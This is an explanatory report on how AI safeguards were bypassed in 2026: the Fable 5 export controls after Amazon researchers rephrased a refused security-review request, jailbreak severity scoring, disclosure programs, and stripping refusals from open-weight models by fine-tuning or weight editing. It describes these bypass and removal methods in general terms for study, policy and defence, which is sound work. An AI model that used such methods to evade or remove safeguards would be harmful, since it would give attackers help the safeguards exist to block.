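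Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", even though another part of the department had acted because the old ones failed.

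### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first program for paying outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps.

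According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials worried that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Kahn explains that a request for repairs might interest an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who learns where the flaw is can try to exploit it in unrepaired copies of the program.

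The government did not set out its technical case when it acted. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

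These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless in themselves, but they do not show what else the method could produce. Testers cannot measure how much better Fable 5 is than other models by using a flaw that every model can find. To measure how much the bypass would help an attacker, they would have to use it on code whose flaws only the strongest models can find, then compare the results with those of the same model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its announcement does not describe a test of this kind.

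The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the list of flaws. Anthropic did not mention the demonstration in its June 12 statement, and later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests of repairs. They may be both tests and exploits, because a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop.

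About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they already used other models for the same work. Their opinion is useful evidence of what other models can do, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding because, as Moussouris notes, her colleagues had not read the report.

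The suspension is weak evidence that the bypass was dangerous, because officials may have had other motives. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and had labeled it a supply-chain risk for Pentagon contractors. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic might have inflamed tensions by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some controls on AI exports may be justified, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the suspension.

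### What counts as a jailbreak

The government treated Amazon's finding as a jailbreak because the model had refused a request and the researchers got the result anyway. The security expert Bruce Schneier took the same view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that Anthropic's restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". On this view, a method can be a jailbreak even if the answers are of very little use to an attacker.

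Moussouris disagreed, writing, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026). She considers finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable security work a model can do. If the request was legitimate, the model was wrong to refuse it at first, and the researchers had only reworded it.

Her position awkwardly implies that whether a method is a jailbreak depends on who uses it. If a criminal and a bank's security team sent Fable 5 the same request and got the same answer, only the criminal would have bypassed a safeguard.

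Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" in two ways that June. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. By that definition, Amazon's finding was not a jailbreak. But on June 30 Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported so far as "minor", a category for those that work only on requests unlikely to be harmful. The later usage is more practical because it separates whether a safeguard failed from how much the failure matters. Under the earlier one, a company could truthfully say that nobody had jailbroken its model even if users regularly got past its filters.

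Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic did fix the particular technique, but it admits that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to work with these interruptions, while attackers could use other models. Anthropic's policy later moved closer to her position, and Fable 5.1 users can now get much of what Amazon's researchers obtained without a workaround.

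### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it sorted bypasses into three kinds. A minor bypass gets an answer to a request that the filter blocks only as part of its safety margin, such as a request to find a flaw that any other model could find. A narrow harmful bypass gets one specific kind of help that the filter exists to stop, such as a working exploit for one type of flaw. A universal bypass gets answers to a whole class of harmful requests.

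These categories combine how dangerous the answers are (minor or harmful) with how many kinds of request the method works on (narrow or universal). A method that works on many subjects is therefore still minor if it produces only harmless material on each.

The best-known public claim against Fable 5 came shortly after its release, when Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaking AI models, announced that they had "liberated" it. They posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

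According to Anthropic, the method got the model to continue after it had declined a request, but did not defeat the separate filters that guard against the worst risks. If so, the user bypassed only the refusal training. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anybody had got dangerous material past those filters. This account comes from the company that makes the model, but the screenshots do not prove the larger claim either. Proof would require dangerous answers from Fable 5 itself, across many requests, checked by somebody who knows the subject.

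AISI produced stronger evidence that a universal bypass was possible. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic called this progress toward a universal jailbreak, but said on June 12 that no tester had yet found one. That statement leaves out how quickly AISI was advancing. A group with the institute's skills and more time might have found one, though it would have risked detection on an ordinary account.

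No universal bypass of Fable 5 was known when Anthropic announced the model's return on June 30, and FAR.AI's automated search in July found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But by August 3 somebody had found a universal bypass that made Sol help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he had no interest in making its search look incomplete. The Sol bypass is also a reason to be cautious about the search's failure to find one for Fable 5.

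Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Critical is the highest level on a scale the company proposed in July, so this does not rule out a jailbreak one level lower. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test the model before its release. Other outside organizations did, but AISI had come closest to a universal bypass of the model's predecessor.

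### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale resulted from the June dispute. Anthropic wanted companies and governments to have a common way to describe how serious a bypass is, and published an early draft with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that use Mythos models for defense. The scale covers only cybersecurity.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0 for a finding that is only informational to CJS-4 for a critical one. The levels in between are low, medium and high. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. A finding gets points on four axes:

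| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the answers take an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match or greatly speed up an expert's work |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the method works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
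| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can read about it online |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. Capability gain is lower if the model produces a lot of bad output along with the good, because the attacker then needs an expert to tell them apart. A bypass might require a very experienced prompter but let the model do an expert hacker's work, or it might work for anybody but produce only what a beginner could find in a manual.

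Scoring starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the method is. Otherwise, the total points on the four axes give a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own, the company has no quick way to block the method, or the method can be combined with another unfixed bypass.

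### Log4Shell, before and after

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the role of capability gain. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would be above zero. The finding would then get points on the other axes as well.

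If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find the same flaw, the finding is rated CJS-0. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and anybody can read about it, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there. The model has done the same thing as in the earlier case, but the tools available to everyone else have improved since then.

The scale therefore measures how much danger a bypass adds to the world at a given moment, rather than how badly the safeguard failed. Amazon's finding would apparently also be CJS-0, since Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could match it. That rating would be reasonable for deciding whether to recall a model, but poor for an engineer who wants to know whether the filter works, because a method that gets easy requests through might later get harder ones through.

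A rating therefore also goes out of date. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cybersecurity in 5 to 13 months, as Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate, a bypass that gives users a new ability today may add little a year from now. Anyone relying on an old score first needs to repeat the comparison with current tools.

### Problems with the scale

Capability gain has far more influence on the result than the other axes, but only at zero. Suppose that each axis runs from 0 to 4. A public method that works easily on many targets, but gives attackers only slightly more than they already have, would score

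1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13

If a reviewer decided that the same method gave attackers nothing extra, it would drop straight to CJS-0. A secret method that did an expert's work on a few targets, with some effort, might score

4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6

The secret method could be more dangerous in the hands of the one group that has it. Reviewers can correct for this by raising its level, though the outcome then depends on their judgment. If they wrongly score capability gain too high, they cannot make the opposite correction, because they are not allowed to lower a level.

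The choice between 0 and 1 would have mattered most in the June dispute, and it depends on which tools count as already available. Anthropic's comparison included its own models and competitors' models. A developer that has released a model that will find certain flaws can therefore point to it when someone bypasses the next model's safeguards. Poor safeguards at one company would also lower the scores of bypasses at every other company, because the same help would already be available. This method gives companies no reason to be stricter than their least careful competitor, though it may be the right way to estimate the added danger.

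The companies would also be scoring their own products. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors rating the flaws in their own software, and expects the same doubts about credibility. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic had a particularly strong incentive in June, when a finding of no capability gain supported its case for returning its best product to the market. To check such a finding, outsiders need the report and access to the models so that they can run the comparison themselves.

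CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency handle reports and assess severity. Its proposal also has four axes, three of which roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a bypass works for one exchange, a long conversation, or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. This axis would have helped describe AISI's work on Fable 5, which moved from single exchanges to longer tasks over several days. One problem with government scoring is that the department that decides how dangerous a model is may belong to an administration in a dispute with the model's maker, as happened in June.

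Resilient Cyber raises another objection, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gave companies a common vocabulary, but many decided what to fix first using only its scores, which do not show whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. One study found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and US federal policy has since replaced CVSS-driven deadlines with a method that considers more of the circumstances.

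A rating for jailbreaks could be misused in the same way. The same bypass is a minor nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot and an emergency in a model that can change a company's live systems. A CJS level describes the method, so the business using the model has to work out how serious the bypass is for its own system. Resilient Cyber suspects that most businesses won't do this, since most didn't with CVSS.

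The article favors having an independent body own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP has been developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, which had reached version 0.8. The project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and government agencies, as well as the article's writer. Moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' control but keep them involved.

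Anthropic called its July proposal an early draft and asked for criticism. Its September documentation for Fable 5.1 still linked to that draft, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised version.

### Reporting a bypass

A severity scale helps only with reported bypasses, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that reporting is often difficult or impossible. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave's organization tests models for several developers. Both would benefit from the changes they propose, but they also have direct experience with the current system.

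In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programs that pay outsiders for finding weaknesses in their safeguards against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher cannot see. Participants may not discuss their findings outside the program without permission, and Anthropic applies this rule even to weaknesses it has already fixed.

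Anthropic handles cybersecurity bypasses differently. After the June suspension it opened a program on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anybody can submit a bypass of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models it affects. The program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the program but note that Anthropic keeps the stricter rules for weapons. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had acted over cybersecurity. Another explanation is that a published bypass for biological weapons could do more harm, although that would justify withholding the details for longer, not the whole finding indefinitely.

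Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method. Nobody acknowledged receiving their report. SpaceXAI directs researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

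Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies leave reports unanswered, because a written record that a company knew about a dangerous weakness could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned about this incentive, but have no evidence that it explains any particular case.

The security industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw and waits, usually for a few months, before publishing. This gives the company time to fix its product, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. During that time the researcher can also warn others who are affected. An indefinite nondisclosure agreement removes the deadline and can leave researchers unsure whether they may tell a second company about a method that also works on its model.

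This practice does not fit jailbreaks perfectly. A software company can often repair the exact mistake that caused a flaw, but a retrained filter may stop the reported method and miss a variation on it, so publication could help attackers even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, while researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far methods for handling software flaws carry over to AI safeguards.

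In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected company at once. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but the tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

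Amazon could get the government's attention without a public reporting program because its chief executive could speak to the White House. In a post that Ma quotes, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that the result might make AI companies less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. Anthropic, however, has promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes.

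## Removing safeguards from models anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights until it stops refusing requests, then share the altered model, which may end up on thousands of computers.

### Why refusal can go while knowledge stays

Refusal training teaches a model not to give certain answers, but it doesn't remove the knowledge needed to give them. The tendency to refuse is therefore a small addition to what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights can reverse it by training the model further or editing the weights directly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes 2024 research that found a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request.

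WYSU quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that removing a model's safeguards once took a senior employee at a leading AI lab, but that anybody with a $400 laptop can now do it.

People can also remove refusal training by accident. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on examples that contained only safe answers, including many refusals of harmful requests. The model complied with 3% of requests about biological weapons before this training and 77% afterwards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could remove its refusals in the same way without noticing.

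### Nine ways of altering 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested how reliably safeguards can be removed. The researchers tried nine ways of altering 21 open-weight models. Seven were deliberate attacks, and two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and method, they made 40 attempts with different settings. An automated grader scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

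Each of the 21 models had at least one altered copy that scored above 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special protection, the worst copies scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

These figures include only copies that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Including more heavily damaged copies would have made the results look worse but less meaningful. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful copy of one Qwen model regardless of damage, its accuracy on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged will agree to any request but is unlikely to give useful answers.

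The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* covers 21 models, none with more than about 8 billion weights, so "leading" is a slight overstatement. Some had few safeguards to remove, including base models, which have had no refusal training, and a Mistral chat model that scored 0.64 before anybody altered it. The grader is another limitation, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong.

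The researchers also tried this on two larger models, with fewer attempts. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, about the same as or higher than smaller models in the same families. These results suggest that larger models are no harder to alter, at least up to 70 billion weights.

### Measuring the safety gap

A model stripped of its safeguards is only as dangerous as its knowledge allows. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measured the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They used Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

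Asking for real weapon instructions and checking whether they worked would have been dangerous, so they combined two safer measurements. One was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The other was the share of openly dangerous requests with which the model complied. They multiplied the two:

dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

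For the 405-billion-weight Llama model and biological weapons, accuracy was 0.85 both before and after the researchers removed its refusals by retraining. Compliance rose from 0.03 to 0.80. The calculation is

with safeguards: 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03

without safeguards: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

so the safety gap is 0.68 − 0.03 = 0.65. All of it comes from the model's greater willingness to answer, since its knowledge didn't change. The same calculation for smaller Llama models gives the following results:

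| Weights | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the original and altered models widens with size. It was wider for the largest model they tested than for the smallest, but slightly narrower at 70 billion weights than at 8 billion, because the unaltered 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the requests. The smallest Qwen model was an extreme case, with hardly any safeguard to remove. It complied with 74% of requests about biological weapons as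 released, and with only 51% after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples.

The absolute numbers can overstate a model's dangerous capability. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of the questions right. If it also complied with every request, it would score about 0.25 for dangerous capability. Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are too high if accuracy is lower on dangerous requests.

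### Removal in the largest models

Removing refusals from the largest models is less certain to work, and it often makes a model worse. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from smaller Llama models by editing the weights directly, the models still answered trivia questions almost as well as before, but the team could not produce a good copy of the 405-billion-parameter model this way. Retraining that model did remove its refusals, but made its answers somewhat worse.

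Retraining harmed large models' performance less than small models'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the smallest Llama model's trivia answers fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the largest model's fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested the more recent GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that, with its restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

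Others have been less successful at removing refusals from the same model. One altered GLM-5.3 shared online still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, according to the person sharing it. Even if an altered model complied with every request, its answers might not be as good as the original's.

Removing the safeguards from a very large model is difficult, and a person who tries it alone may fail or end up with a damaged copy. This matters less to other users, because one skilled group can do the work once and publish the result. Hardware is a more lasting obstacle, because a model with a trillion weights won't run on an ordinary home computer. A user has to rent servers or pay somebody who runs the altered model as a service, and either arrangement involves another company that could notice the misuse.

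### Counting the altered models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that their safeguards had been removed. By September 2025 there were 8,608 matching repositories, each usually holding one model, with 43.1 million downloads between them.

Sokhansanj points out that a single popular Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, and that Hugging Face hosted more than two million models. The altered models were about 0.4% of that total. A person may also download the same model again for each new computer, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users. The search for altered models included broad terms such as "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 it found may still have had their refusal training.

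Sokhansanj checked what the labels meant by sending 50 harmful requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. The requests were plain questions, nearly all with no jailbreak attempt. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. For requests such as designing a phishing message, compliance rose from about zero in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones. Model size made no consistent difference, and only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense.

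The 61-point difference is only a rough measure of what removal does, because it compares two groups of models rather than each model with its own original. Sokhansanj also based part of the request set on Chinese rules about political and social stability, so some requests were harmful only in a legal sense, and many people outside China would see no reason for a model to refuse them.

Later counts used different labels, so they can't be combined with Sokhansanj's figure or the 11,598 "uncensored" models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* to show a trend. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models tagged as having no guardrails in July 2026. WYSU's counts for 2024 and 2026 are comparable with each other because both cover models altered by directly editing the weights. They rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

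A few accounts supply most of what people download. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five had 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. Hugging Face could reduce the supply considerably by acting against a small number of uploaders. Its rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed was not necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Similar models stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

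Taking down altered models would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of one popular removal tool told reporters that he was working to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face banned altered models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from mass distribution. A ban would mainly stop people who would download a ready-made model but wouldn't make one.

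### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers are trying to build refusal into a model's weights so that removing it takes almost as much work as training a new model. They may repeatedly attack the model during training and reward it for continuing to refuse, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, which is called unlearning.

Researchers usually judge these safeguards by how many steps of fine-tuning they survive. In each step, a computer processes a small batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights slightly. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. One reason is that the inventors tend to train and test against a narrow range of attacks.

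Hossain and colleagues came to a similar conclusion. Their 21 models included five Llama variants that other teams had already hardened, and the safeguards failed in all five. They then applied seven published defenses to three models themselves. Four of the defenses barely changed the average result of the deliberate attacks on two of those models. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that their scores on the general test fell from around 40% to below 10%, and the altered copies still gave harmful answers. The seventh lowered the average harmfulness score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

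The defenses did better against weaker attacks. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted one of them for a much milder form of harmful fine-tuning, the score on a Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82 against every defense they adjusted this way. One of the hardened Llama variants also lost less of its safety training than the ordinary version when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data. So these methods may keep a business from removing safeguards by accident, even though they don't stop someone from removing them deliberately.

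A defense that really survived thousands of steps might still not be enough. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that rate, ten times as many steps would cost hundreds of dollars, which would deter few serious criminals. Collecting suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how big.

Another weakness of unlearning, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), is that users can bring deleted knowledge back by putting it in their prompts, because capable models learn so well from what they read during a conversation. The framework also describes early proposals to encrypt the weights so that people can run or modify a model only after an authorized decryption step. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a model as large as today's best.

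### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers could avoid the need to hide knowledge by never giving it to the model. This changes the other half of the safety gap calculation. If the 405-billion Llama model had known so little biology that it could only guess, retraining it to comply would have given

0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

instead of 0.68. Anyone who removed the refusals would have a willing model with little to tell them.

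Casper and colleagues describe *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study led by their co-author Kyle O'Brien, which filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The trained model had much less knowledge of the subject and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it. To undo the protection, an attacker has to supply the missing science, which is harder than extracting knowledge a model already has.

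The model could still answer questions about biological threats effectively when the researchers gave it a document containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web. But human experts are better than beginners at finding the right page and recognizing its importance, and the same may be true of models. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this on large models.

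Filtering doesn't always work, either. OpenAI researchers tried a version of it in their 2025 study of the open-weight model gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The two results are hard to compare because developers rarely say how much data they removed.

The method seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general behavior such as rudeness or readiness to refuse. It may be of little use against hacking, because a model that has learned nothing about attacks will also be bad at defending against them.

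### Testing an altered copy before release

A developer that can't prevent others from removing its model's safeguards can still test what removal would expose, by removing them itself, training the altered copy to be as harmful as possible, and measuring what it can do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 before publishing the weights. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

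Dombrowski and colleagues' figures show why testing only the intact model is misleading. With safeguards in place, the smallest and largest Llama models scored 0.01 and 0.03 for biology and would have looked about equally safe. Removing the safeguards raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.68.

When a developer tests a model's safeguards by attacking them, the result depends on how hard it tries. A halfhearted attempt will produce a reassuring result, which the company has a commercial reason to want. Even a thorough test covers only the attack methods known at the time, and the weights stay in circulation after people invent better ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a proper risk assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

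Testing also leaves the model unchanged, so it reduces misuse only if the developer is willing to change its plans when the result is bad.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives a developer time to reconsider before publishing a model's weights. The developer first offers the model on its own servers, perhaps only to selected users, and watches how people use it. It may also let them fine-tune the model there. If it finds a serious problem, it can fix the model or keep the weights private.

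Releasing a model in stages can achieve little when the stages are short, as Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows. The company ran the model on its own servers for 11 days before publishing the weights. During that time, British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, but the company published the weights as planned.

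The company would learn more from a longer first stage, but mostly about people who don't mind being watched, because a careful criminal who knows the weights will be released can wait for them.

A developer can also publish most of a model's weights and keep the rest on its own servers, so that the model runs only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues see two main difficulties. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small, and the user's computer has to exchange data with the server for every word, which slows the model down. Such a model also isn't truly open, because people can't run it on their own.

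### The case for open weights

The researchers who have done most to show that safeguards are easy to remove often favor open weights, which their own work depends on. Hossain and colleagues could not have altered 21 models without the weights, and Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best of its time. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who took part in the 21-model study, told the University of Waterloo that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability".

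Another benefit is privacy. A law firm or hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential documents to an AI company, or accept that company's rules on how long it keeps them.

Open weights also make users independent of the provider. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would not interrupt a business running an open-weight model on its own machines. Countries that will never train an advanced model can run one under their own laws. In these cases, users choose open weights because nobody can take a copy back, which also makes the weights hard to control.

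Some people defend models with their safeguards removed. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police may want one to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of the removal tool objects on principle to a "very small set of entities" deciding what everyone's models may say, and fears that otherwise only the powerful would have unrestricted AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect.

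People who want limits on publishing weights mostly accept the benefits of open models but argue that not every model has to be open to provide them. A hospital that wants to summarize patient records in private doesn't need a model that can write exploits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports work on safer open-weight models but warns that some models might enable acute forms of misuse if developers published the weights, even with safeguards. The argument for withholding these models is that publication is permanent, while a company that holds back the weights can still release them later, when it knows more about the risks.

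The knowledge that helps a model assist with medical research can also help somebody cause harm, so developers can't always remove the danger without losing the benefit. Withholding a model also achieves little if another company has already published an equally capable one. The decision to release a model matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous ability, but its developer may not know it has built such a model unless it tests altered copies. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to share their methods and test results as well as their weights.

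## Models supplied without some or all safeguards

Some developers supply models that refuse less than their ordinary ones, so the user has nothing to bypass or remove. Such models come in four kinds, which differ in who can get them as well as in what they lack:

| Kind | What it lacks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Refusal training, which the developer has not yet done | The developer, or everyone if the developer publishes the weights |
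| Helpful-only model | Refusal training, which the developer left out on purpose | The developer's staff and selected testers |
| Trusted-access model | Some filters or refusals, usually in one field | Customers the provider has approved |
| Public product with loose rules | Whatever limits its maker chose not to set | Anyone |

### Base models and helpful-only models

A base model has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It may answer a question, or it may add more questions as if it were writing an exam, so it can fail to help without refusing.

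A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions, but its developer has not trained it to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic makes such models while training Claude and uses them for testing. It reports that the helpful-only version of its September 2026 model still refused, or did badly on, a small fraction of harmful and dual-use biology tasks. That version may have learned some refusals from ordinary text, as the base version of Llama 2 did.

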